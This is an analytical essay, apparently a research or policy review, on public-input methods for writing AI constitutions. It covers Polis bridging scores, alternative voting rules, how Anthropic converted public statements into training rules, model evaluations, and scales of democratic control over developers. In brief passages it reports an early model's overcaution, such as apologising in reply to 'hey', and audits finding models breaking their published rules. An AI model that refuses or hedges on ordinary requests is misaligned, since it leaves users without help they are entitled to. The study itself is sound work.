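With a cutoff of 0.723, a statement that nine in ten people in every group support passes with two or three groups and fails with four. The number of groups would not have shortened Anthropic's list, because the organisers would have kept adding statements until they had 95 ideas, but it could have changed which statements came first. An organiser who used the same cutoff for a conversation with a different number of groups could unintentionally make the test much stricter or looser. Taking the square root of the score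 for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on would make scores comparable across conversations.

Chance also affects the order. Suppose a statement gets 139 votes, the highest possible average for Anthropic's statements, split equally between two groups. If true support is 85 per cent in both groups, the standard error of each group's figure is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 69.5), or 4.3 percentage points. The standard error of the GAC is then about √2 × 0.85 × 0.043, or 0.05, so a statement with a true score of 0.70 would score above the cut-off about one time in three. Chance hardly matters at the top of the list, where the highest score was 0.96, but near the cut-off, whether a principle was used to train the model depended partly on which participants happened to see it.

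### Votes that nobody cast

The illustration assumes that Polis shows every statement equally often, which it does not. The software chooses what to show next at random, but favours some statements over others. Small and colleagues give the weight as

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²,

where N is the number of votes a statement already has and E is larger for statements that help to place people on the map. The last term gives new statements a strong boost, which fades as votes come in. Because the software squares the whole expression, a statement with 90 per cent agreement is four times as likely to appear as one with 45 per cent, if everything else is equal. This makes good use of participants' time, since it quickly identifies statements with broad appeal. But an organiser ends up knowing least about unpopular statements, including any that had bad luck with their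 first few voters.

Several papers in social choice theory deal with these gaps. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that choosing statements by agreement is equivalent to electing a committee by approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like. Theorists have studied such elections closely, but they usually assume that voters consider every candidate. In the Taiwanese Uber conversation, the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 submitted statements, or about 5 per cent. The paper proposes estimating the missing information and using earlier votes to choose which statements to show new participants, so that their votes supply the information that is most needed.

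*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) tests selection methods on 18 Polis datasets. It counts every missing or neutral vote as a disapproval, the most pessimistic assumption for those methods, on the grounds that the votes people cast may not reliably predict the ones they didn't. Polis fills in missing votes with the average when it looks for groups and ignores them when it calculates GAC. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) also uses Polis data and counts only support as approval, which treats a person who was unsure like one who objected. None of these treatments is obviously right, since someone who never saw a statement might have strongly objected to it.

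The 2025 paper also shows why a weak test of representation can be too easy to pass. In its data, 56.3 per cent of responses were approvals. If people's votes on different statements were independent, 98 per cent of people would approve of at least one statement in any set of five. An organiser could truthfully say of nearly any list that almost everyone liked something on it.

### The pair that bridging dropped

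According to Huang and colleagues, the opposed seed statements on the common good and individual liberty both failed because the opinion groups did not agree on them. Few people who think about it can support both statements. If 70 per cent of each group prefers the common good and 30 per cent prefers liberty, the statements score 0.49 and 0.09, and both fail even though the groups have exactly the same opinions. If 90 per cent of one group prefers the common good and 90 per cent of the other prefers liberty, both statements score 0.09. The rule therefore rejects both statements whether the groups share a clear majority view or are deeply divided. Keeping either statement would have required at least 72.3 per cent support for it in each group.

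The resulting constitution included principles about encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy but did not rank them. The model therefore has to choose which to favour when, for example, a user asks how to get round a vaccination rule at work. Majority rule would have given the developer an instruction, but it would have overruled a large minority on a question of principle. Bridging avoided overruling either side, but it also took away the participants' chance to decide.

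A more informative procedure would report contested statements alongside accepted ones. GAC also discards agreement when both groups reject a statement. "AI should not give advice" failed for lack of overall support. If most people disagreed with it rather than passing, they were telling the company that they wanted advice, but no principle recorded this. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) mentions a score that would detect shared rejection. For two groups with support a and b, the score is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is high when both groups accept the statement or both reject it.

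### Does low polarisation mean agreement?

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes. They measured it for each statement as

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|.

The index is 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, and 1 when the two sides tie. The median was 0.25, so a typical statement might have had 85 per cent agreeing, 10 per cent disagreeing and 5 per cent unsure. When the organisers adjusted the index for passes, the median fell to 0.23. They concluded that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave.

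The participants agreed with most of the statements they saw. But the index is a poor guide to whether they were divided, because it measures how close the vote was and ignores who disagreed. If 900 people support a statement and all 100 members of a close-knit group oppose it, the index is 0.20. That is better than the median in Anthropic's experiment, even though the statement divides the two groups completely.

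A median also depends on which statements are in the pool. After moderation, the pool still contained at least ten statements about objectivity and twelve about honesty and accuracy, which the organisers merged only later. Each counted as much as a statement about liberty or the common good. If participants had written twenty more statements that a chatbot should tell the truth, measured polarisation would probably have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

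Vague wording is another possible cause of the agreement. Many people expect a vague statement to attract support from opposing sides, since each can read it in its own way. Dong and colleagues tested this, measuring a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it permits. They asked a varied group of raters whether the policy permits or prohibits each of a set of specific cases. If a share x of the judgements on a case is "permits", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when the split is 80 to 20, and 1 when it is even. The policy's ambiguity is its average score across the cases.

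They applied the measure to the Taiwanese Uber conversation and to three Polis conversations about climate policy in Austria, on energy, housing, and production and consumption. Ambiguous statements did not get more support across the opinion groups in any of the four. Dong and colleagues found something similar in a British experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for small groups with differing opinions. As the drafts became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the number who disagreed changed little.

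This is some evidence, though not strong, against dismissing the public's agreement as an effect of vague language. The raters were language models, and their scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of human raters in the one subject where Dong and colleagues compared them, university rules on free speech. The analysis did not account for the length of statements or the effects of translation. The Taiwanese and Austrian participants were also discussing public policy, where a vague proposal can look like an evasion. People may be more willing to accept a vague statement that a chatbot should be "kind".

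Even if vagueness didn't produce the agreement, it limits what the agreement can settle. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same AI constitution agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time.

### Minorities that the software cannot see

GAC protects the groups that Polis finds, and a minority may not be one of them. Suppose that 5 per cent of participants are blind and strongly object to a principle that everybody else accepts. If they are spread evenly across two opinion groups, support is 95 per cent in each, so the score is 0.90 and the principle passes easily. A minority spread this way in Anthropic's sample would have had no more protection than under a simple majority vote.

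Chooi and colleagues criticise bridging for this reason, and propose a rule that gives guarantees to every possible set of voters. The rule uses the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of the proportional veto core. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and smaller groups need a larger share. A group with 30 per cent of the voters must prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives, while a group with 5 per cent can block only statements that all its members rank in roughly the bottom twentieth. Small minorities can therefore avoid the statements they find worst, without anyone having to identify those minorities in advance.

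Chooi and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a hundred statements, 99 of them neutral and one insulting to a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best, it wins under the Schulze method, the voting rule used in the Habermas Machine. Under the proportional veto core, any group with more than 1 per cent of the voters can block it. In their simulations, which used opinions written by ChatGPT, the Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked.

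The rule is harder to use than GAC. People have to compare statements instead of just agreeing or disagreeing, and the procedure picks only one statement, while a constitution needs dozens. The rule also shifts some power to whoever generates the alternatives. If the drafting system wrote 50 insulting statements and 50 neutral ones, the minority would need more than half of the voters to block an insult. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the statements.

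Another criticism concerns the weight of each group. *Community by Design* (2025) says that GAC captures a crucial goal but calls the metric "largely ad hoc". Multiplication gives a group of 200 as much influence as a group of 800, and nobody has derived this from a principle of fairness. The paper describes an alternative in which larger groups get more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. If the weights were the square root of membership, a group of 800 would count twice as much as a group of 200, and statement X in the earlier example would have 83 per cent support. It would have 90 per cent if every person counted equally and 75 per cent if every group did.

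Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think that such weights should themselves be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They want to prevent developers from overriding the public with technical arguments. Anthropic's cut-off is a mild example of what worries them, since the organisers set it partly to make training more likely to succeed.

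### Other ways to count

No voting rule protects everything people might want to protect. The table compares GAC with the main alternatives, including some that teams in OpenAI's grant programme used.

| Method | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | Equal weight for each voter and a clear decision | Safety for a group that is always outvoted |
| GAC | Each opinion group that the software finds | Decisions on questions that divide people |
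| Pairwise ranking | A clear order of priorities | Knowledge of whether people accept the winner |
| Quadratic voting | Small groups with strong feelings | Simplicity and resistance to fake accounts |
| Collective Dialogues | Groups that the organiser names in advance | People whose objections follow other lines |
| Generative social choice | A place for each large body of opinion | A single position that everyone can accept |
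| Proportional veto core | Any minority, from the options it likes least | Ease of voting |

Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at setting priorities. Pairwise ranking, the method used on All Our Ideas, makes up for this weakness. In the Public constitution, the principle that a response should be the least scary has the same standing as the principle that AI should not threaten humanity. Choices between pairs would have shown which one people cared about more. However, a statement can win just because the alternatives are worse. Majority preferences can also be circular. If a third of people rank honesty above kindness above privacy, a third rank kindness above privacy above honesty, and a third rank privacy above honesty above kindness, then two-thirds prefer honesty to kindness, two-thirds kindness to privacy, and two-thirds privacy to honesty.

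The Inclusive.AI team used quadratic voting, which measures strength of feeling directly. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one question takes n² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on a single question or five votes on each of four. Suppose 80 people are mildly against a feature for disabled users and spend one credit each, while 20 people need it badly and spend all 100. The feature wins by 200 votes to 80, but would lose an ordinary vote by 80 to 20. The method depends on each person having one budget. Someone with two accounts can cast 20 votes on a question for 200 credits, while an honest participant would need 400.

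The Collective Dialogues team also looked for support across groups, but it defined them by characteristics such as party, age and religion instead of by clusters in the votes. This is much easier to explain to the public, because people can understand "most Democrats and most Republicans agree" without knowing about principal components analysis. However, organisers have to collect personal details, which Anthropic's organisers chose not to use, and decide which characteristics count. The team reasonably presented support of 70 to 75 per cent in each group as broad agreement, but Anthropic's rule would have rejected a statement with 75 per cent support in each of two groups, because its GAC would be 0.56. Claims of consensus from different experiments may therefore refer to quite different amounts of agreement.

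Generative social choice, the Harvard team's project, produces a representative set of statements instead of a single agreed position. Chooi and colleagues point out that this guarantees minorities representation without requiring common ground within any one statement. For Anthropic's question, the method could have kept both the common good and individual liberty on the list if each had enough support. The list would have reflected public opinion accurately but made an awkward constitution, because Constitutional AI draws one principle at a time, and training would have pushed the model towards liberty at one step and the common good at another. It would be more useful for choosing what an assembly should discuss next, or for offering users a choice between differently trained models.

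## Turning public statements into training rules

A Polis vote produces statements such as "The AI should be kind", while Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two answers. Huang and colleagues converted the statements by hand into 75 rules. The participants did not help with the conversion or vote on the final wording.

### Merging and rewording

The organisers first removed repeats from the highest-scoring statements, then combined those that expressed similar ideas. This turned roughly 70 statements into 34 rules. The other 41 rules each came from a single statement. Finally, the organisers fitted every rule to the template "Choose the response that...", changing as little as they could. The table shows one rule from start to finish.

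| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Public statement | "The AI should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", followed by "Always stick with facts" |
| Public statement | "The AI should remain unbiased and state only proven facts" |
| Merged statement | "The AI should stick with facts over opinion" |
| Training rule | "Choose the response that most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" |

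The rule fairly summarises what the two statements have in common, but it omits "concern for all" and the requirement that facts be proven. Other merges made a request broader. One of the three statements behind the rule on balance called for information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum". The final rule favours information that reflects "all sides of a situation", wording that applies to settled facts, such as the shape of the earth, as well as to political questions, such as tax policy.

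Merging statements also creates rules whose support nobody has measured. The organisers combined separate statements about the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities into one rule. If 85 per cent of participants had agreed with each of the three, the share who agreed with all three could be anywhere from 55 to 85 per cent. The votes can't narrow this down much, because the average participant voted on only 38 of the 275 statements. If Polis had shown statements at random, only about three of the 1,002 participants would have voted on any given three. For bland statements like these, the true figure is probably near the top of the range.

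The template also changed the meaning of statements by turning requirements into comparisons. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became a preference for the response "least intended to provide misinformation". When both answers contain a falsehood, the model still has to pick one, and the word "intended" seems to excuse honest mistakes, which the original statement did not. The template also turned mild wishes into superlatives. Someone who agrees that a chatbot should be friendly may not want the friendliest answer, particularly when asking about a cancer diagnosis.

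In an October 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues describe an alternative that would have avoided some of this. They could have asked the model to choose the response "most consistent with" a public statement, quoted unchanged. They decided against it because it differed from the style of Anthropic's own constitution, which they knew worked in training.

In *C3AI*, a study of how to write and test such constitutions, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left out the Public constitution because researchers had altered the participants' statements. Instead, they took the 20 original statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement, and had a language model reword them. They checked the model's rewording for all 185 principles in their collection, and 88.5 per cent needed no correction. Using a model takes some discretion away from the organisers, but it gives participants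 no more control over the phrasing.

The wording of a rule affects what it does. Kyrychenko and colleagues gave a model pairs of answers that people had already compared, and had it choose between them using one principle at a time. The odds that the model made the same choice as the people were 27 per cent higher with positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" answer, than with negatively worded ones. An organiser who rewrites "should not be unreliable" as "most reliable", even if only to tidy the wording, can therefore change which answers a model learns to prefer.

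Huang and colleagues published a table of their merges, so outsiders can check most of these decisions. The table contains at least one mistake. It lists two statements about asking users for clarification beside the rule on accepting people of different races, ages and religions. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose that every provision of a publicly written constitution should be traceable to its source. They also want contested provisions to include minority versions, with the same body drafting both texts. Otherwise, they warn, the minority's version may be systematically worse written and could lose the argument for that reason, even though the document officially preserves the minority's position. They have tested their procedure only in a simulation of good and bad actors, without training a model. A simpler safeguard for Anthropic's experiment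 would have been to send the 75 rules back to some of the participants and ask whether the wording still expressed what they had supported.

### The dispute over duplicates

The organisers debated whether to remove duplicate statements. If many people independently write that a chatbot should be unbiased, the repetition may show how much they care about it, and keeping every version would have preserved that weight. But Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so people may repeat an idea just because they haven't seen it. The organisers also didn't know how a long, repetitive list would affect training. They removed the duplicates, and wrote afterwards that they were not sure they had made the right trade-off.

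Because Constitutional AI draws rules at random, merging statements reduced the influence of popular themes and increased that of one-off ideas. Without merging, the list would have had roughly 110 entries, ten of them about objectivity and bias. If training drew each entry equally often, those ten would have made up about 9 per cent of the draws. After merging, four rules on the subject made up 5 per cent. The share for the rule that a response should be the "least scary", which came from a single statement, rose from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent.

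The number of times an idea was submitted would have been a poor measure of its importance. Moderators had already deleted some duplicates, and participants had to cast 30 votes before writing anything, so the number of versions left depended partly on the rules of the exercise. The organisers' decision to remove the remaining duplicates was defensible, but weighting every idea equally is no better justified than the accidental weighting it replaced.

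The organisers also edited out the public's repetitions, although Anthropic's employees could emphasise a value by repeating it. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the Standard constitution repeats itself, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Four of its 58 principles are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, so that concern gets about 7 per cent of the draws.

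### Choices inside the training

Huang and colleagues trained the Public and Standard models on the same collection of harmful prompts to control for differences in the prompts. In the blog post, the organisers call this "likely a mistake", which they noticed too late to correct.

Suppose the prompt is a request to break into a neighbour's wifi and the rule favours the response that is most accessible to people with disabilities. Neither a refusal nor instructions would be obviously more accessible, so the choice between them will be close to arbitrary and the model will learn little about accessibility. Anthropic had developed its prompts to train models against harmful behaviour, which was also the main concern of its own constitution. The public's rules on creativity, clarity and asking for clarification had fewer chances to affect the model. A better design might have added prompts written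 for each constitution and trained both models on the combined set.

The public's rules also covered only harmlessness, because human ratings determined what counted as helpful. The organisers had to decide how to balance the two.

The organisers' early models were, in their word, "annoying". One responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it called "inappropriate and harmful". Harmlessness examples made up so much of the preference model's training data that the model rewarded caution far more than usefulness. The organisers fixed this by reducing the loss weight of those examples, so mistakes on them counted for less in training. They used human evaluations to find a reasonable balance but did not publish the new weight.

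The change was reasonable, since few participants would have wanted a chatbot that responds to a greeting with an apology. But the preference model learned the constitution through the harmlessness examples, so the change also reduced the influence of the public's rules. Participants had voted for a model that was both helpful and harmless, but nobody had asked them how much of one they would give up for the other.

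They hadn't ranked any of the other rules either. Where two rules conflict, the preference model learns from choices made under each. The resulting compromise depends on the mix of prompts and how strongly each rule favors one answer over another, so an outsider could not predict it by reading the constitution.

Anthropic claims in its policy memo that the method incorporates public input "directly" into AI models. This is accurate only in comparison with methods that give the developer a report of public opinion. The organisers found the training harder than expected and doubted that they could have done it without working closely with the inventors of Constitutional AI. A community that wanted to train a model on its own constitution would depend on similar specialists, who would face the same choices about prompts and weights.

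### What changed in the constitution

Huang and colleagues estimated that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. They gave each principle a label of one or two words, such as "objectivity", and looked for matches. Some matches required judgement. For example, they counted the public's rule against sexual harassment as overlapping with an Anthropic principle against insulting, harassing or hateful responses, but called it a borderline case.

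The Public constitution emphasizes objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's constitution does, but it has no close equivalent of Anthropic's rules against appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice, or of those favoring answers suitable for children. One seed statement would have barred the AI from acting as if it were giving official professional advice, but it didn't make the final list.

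### How the two models compared

Both models were about the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. The organisers chose this size to save computing power and work quickly. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, mainly to check that their training had worked. These 2023 systems are far weaker than current ones, and the results are most useful as evidence about the method.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
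|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge and language (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The knowledge and mathematics scores are practically the same, so the public's rules did not make the model less capable. These scores don't measure the model's values, since models with different values can solve equations equally well.

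The Public and Standard models differed most clearly in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) tests this with questions about passages that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the model might be asked which one couldn't use his phone. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion, disability and nationality. The blog post calls the difference "clear but small". The later paper is more positive, concluding that public participation can reduce bias without sacrificing performance.

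The nine category results are not independent, because the same two models answered every question. Nine wins out of nine therefore can't be treated like nine independent coin tosses, which would all come up heads about once in 512 attempts. The organisers trained only one model on each constitution. Repeating the training with different random seeds would have shown how much bias scores vary between models trained on the same constitution.

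It is also unclear which rules caused the improvements. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the especially large improvement on disability. But the improvement on physical appearance was also among the largest, and no rule in the constitution mentions appearance. Another possible explanation is that the Public model declined to choose an answer more often, which is correct when a BBQ question gives too little information.

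The political test gives this explanation some support. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the Public model declining more often to give an opinion, which makes its answers less like people's.

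The model trained on the public's rules resembled the public less on OpinionQA, which measures how closely a model resembles a population, not whether it does what that population wants. The low score may even be a sign that the training worked, because participants had voted for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shares their opinions.

### The disputed harmlessness gap

Paid raters in the United States talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The organisers converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A larger gap between two scores means that the higher-rated side wins more often. On harmlessness, the Standard model led by 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

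The organisers are inconsistent about whether this gap is significant. In the blog post, they reported "no significant differences" in helpfulness or harmlessness. In the paper, published the following year, they write that the harmlessness gap is "only just statistically significant", without explaining the change. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the models equivalent.

The paper also labels the scores inconsistently. The table has a row for "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one. The text describes the same numbers as harmlessness scores, then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful". Most plausibly, raters found the Standard model slightly more harmless, and both "harmfulness" and "helpful" are slips. A gap this small would hardly matter to most users, but it favours the company's constitution, and summaries of the experiment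 tend to leave it out. Anthropic, for example, states in its policy memo that people found the models "equally helpful and harmless".

### Did the model follow the public's rules?

None of the tests directly measured whether the Public model followed the public's rules, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A model could match another in mathematics and show less bias while ignoring most of its constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) nevertheless cited the model's lower bias and equal performance in its announcement of the experiment and wrote, "We'd call this a success!" *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, similarly takes the model's "equivalent, or even superior" performance as pointing towards more democratic alignment.

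Some individual answers differed in suggestive ways. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the Public model answered yes and described them as cruel, while the Standard model answered that it was not comfortable giving advice about animal cruelty. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model answered that it had no view. These answers fit the public's preference for facts. However, two of the organisers had studied both constitutions and written the prompts to produce different answers, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

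One example is weaker than the organisers suggest. They asked both models whether they agreed with the public's rule against providing information without high confidence in it. They recorded the Public model as agreeing because its answer said that accurate information should be a high priority. But the answer went on to say that withholding or qualifying information for lack of confidence "could limit transparency", which comes close to rejecting the rule. Even a model that endorses a rule when asked may still break it in conversation.

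Kyrychenko and colleagues ran the kind of test that was missing, though on Anthropic's 58 principles instead of the public's. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3-8B, and had a judge model compare its answers with those of the original, one principle at a time. The trained model won 45.5 per cent of the time overall, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Its win rate was highest on avoiding aggression, at 62.7 per cent, but was 25.7 per cent on friendliness and 34.3 per cent on respect for human rights. It did better on negatively worded principles than on positive ones, which is worrying because the Public constitution's rules are mostly positive.

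The same model did improve on standard safety tests. Its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 0.447 to 0.580, and it refused fewer harmless requests. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks while poorly following the principles that supposedly produced those scores. The study used a simpler training method than Anthropic's and a small model as judge, so its figures are weak evidence of how the Public model would have scored. Its training prompts also came from a harmlessness collection, which may have disadvantaged principles such as friendliness, much as in Anthropic's experiment.

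Researchers have since begun to audit commercial models against their developers' documents. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 20 test prompts for each statement and had other models judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's 2023 constitution 84 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's Model Spec 79 per cent of the time. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* uses long adversarial conversations to test 205 requirements from Anthropic's newer constitution and 197 from the Model Spec. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers who split the Anthropic document into 205 rules found that newer models trained on it broke far fewer of them than older models did. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe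 OpenAI's own test suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, had three models grade the same stored answers. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges can also apply statements too literally. The Model Spec's statement on imminent harm favors disclaimers and generic safety advice, so in Ahmed and colleagues' audit, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, a result the drafters surely didn't intend.

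Another difficulty is that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested a particular promise, as GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out. In its example, a document on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex discusses avoiding data destruction but does not clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

None of these audits included the Public constitution, though the methods could be applied to it. Even a perfect score would show only that a model follows the 75 rules as the organisers wrote them. Organisers would have to go back to the participants to find out whether the model does what the public wanted. Anthropic's raters had not taken part in the vote, and they judged the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The organisers could have shown the voters some of the same comparisons, without identifying the models, and asked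 which answer was closer to what they had meant.

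## Deciding what the result binds

Once the organisers have turned votes or rankings into rules, the developer can adopt all of them, only the ones it likes, or none. In most of the experiments, the developer could make this choice after seeing the result.

### A scale for handing over power

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) propose a scale of how much of this freedom a developer has given up in *Democratic AI is Possible*. The scale starts from a "unilateral authority", who can decide a matter without anyone else's approval, such as a company writing the rules for its own chatbot. Each higher level passes another part of the decision to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes by stages from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how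 far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which decides when to ask and what about | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | Participants write the rules, and the company can amend or veto them only by a procedure or criteria that it fixed beforehand |
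| L3 | Produces a binding decision | The rules take effect as written unless an agreed process finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and binds | A new round begins when the company is about to deploy a model |
| L5 | Controls its own procedures | Democratic bodies decide when and how to revise the rules, and check one another |

At L1, a recommendation has no effect until somebody at the company acts on it. At L2, it takes effect unless somebody stops it for a type of reason the company announced in advance. L2 also requires more work from participants, because a recommendation like "AI should not manipulate people" is acceptable as advice but too vague to implement as written.

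At L3, a company can still keep control by choosing which questions go to a vote. It could promise to obey every vote it holds and then never hold one about releasing a model. At L4 it can no longer avoid a subject this way. The public takes over choices about the sample, the seed statements and the counting rule only at L5, which Ovadya and colleagues call metagovernance, meaning decisions about how to make decisions.

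A company can be at different levels for different matters. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that puts its release decisions at L2 and its model spec at L4. It could also make a decision binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a particular benchmark.

The level measures how much power has been transferred, not how democratic the arrangement is. A company that held a binding vote on whether its chatbot should use emoji would be at L3, while one that asked for advice on releasing a dangerous model, and followed it, would be at L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want an organisation to state separately which matters a process covers. They also propose a "system card" for judging whether the process is good enough for its level, using criteria such as whether participants were representative and well informed, whether the process could withstand manipulation, and whether the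 public knew about it. They warn that moving a poor process up the scale could bind an organisation to a bad decision.

L2 is also weak if the criteria for a veto are broad. A company that reserves the right to veto anything "not in users' interests" can veto nearly everything and still claim L2. L3 has a similar but smaller loophole because it exempts infeasible decisions. Whoever judges feasibility can end up deciding a question of values, as Anthropic's moderators did when they removed the statement about reporting illegal activity.

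A company that trains language models can promise to adopt a rule word for word, but it can't promise that the model will always follow it. Audits have found leading models breaking some of their developers' published rules. Ovadya and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they ask whether an authority has the technical and legal means to bind itself, as well as the will.

### Where the experiments stand

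Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the move from L0 to L1, because it informed Anthropic's work but left every decision with the company. They think the same exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles, or L3 if it had committed to adopting the result. Neither change would have needed a bigger sample or better software.

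Ovadya and colleagues' highest-placed example from the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board. They put its decisions about individual posts at L4 because these are binding and made regularly. Its broader opinions on Meta's policies don't bind the company and are at L1. The board shows that a large company can hand over final decisions, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta did design its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they only inform its policies and products and are also at L1.

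The other experiments are fairly easy to place on the scale. OpenAI told applicants for its Democratic Inputs grants that the results would not bind it, so the programme was at L1 at most. The risk assembly was also at L1, because OpenAI had promised to respond to the findings but had not promised to adopt them.

Taiwan's 2023 assembly differed in that a government ministry ran it, with the Collective Intelligence Project. It also produced only advice, so it belongs at L1. However, a government can turn advice into rules for every company in its territory, including companies that never consulted anyone, and voters who dislike what it does with the advice can vote it out. People who dislike what OpenAI does with a survey can switch to another chatbot, but they can't vote out its managers. The scale doesn't include this difference because it measures how much power the public process has,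 not whether the authority above it is accountable to anyone.

A government's rules stop at its border, and Ovadya and colleagues point out that AI developers, their users and the risks can all lie beyond the reach of any single state. They also note that some governments are not very democratic themselves.

### How OpenAI's survey reached the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 survey is the clearest case of a developer carrying public input into a document that applies to its products, the Model Spec. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt without reading the Model Spec, and they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI had picked prompts on which people could reasonably disagree.

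This spared participants from reading a long document, but it meant OpenAI had to compare their rankings with written policies. To do this, its researchers built the Model Spec Ranker. They gave a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, the text of the Model Spec and had it rank the same four answers. When the model's ranking differed from the participants', the researchers took this as a sign that the public might disagree with the document.

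On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is less informative than it looks. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work with the same data does, random ranking would score 50. More importantly, OpenAI had already trained the ranker, GPT-5, on data about human preferences, and the company acknowledges that this probably influences how the model interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could estimate how much by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec, or with a deliberately altered one. If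 agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence that the public supports the written policies. But the prompts came from contentious areas, so people may agree with the Spec more often on ordinary requests.

The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes:

- **Automated**: A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the altered text, and the researchers kept the drafts that brought it closer to the participants. One version of the system read large batches of conversations and another read them one at a time, and the two produced much the same proposals.
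- **Human-first**: A researcher read through the participants' preferences and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it.

The human-first method picked up things the automated one missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI wants to involve many more participants, and a researcher couldn't read everything at that scale.

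The automated method selects wording that changes how a particular model ranks answers. People may not endorse that wording, and adding participants would not fix the problem. OpenAI warns that the results can depend on which model does the ranking. It also admits that it did not show participants the final proposals, and that it would have to go back and ask them to know for certain what they wanted. OpenAI couldn't simply have moved this process to L2 or L3, because the participants never produced a decision. A promise to adopt the outcome would have bound the company to what its researchers and models thought the participants meant.

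### What OpenAI adopted

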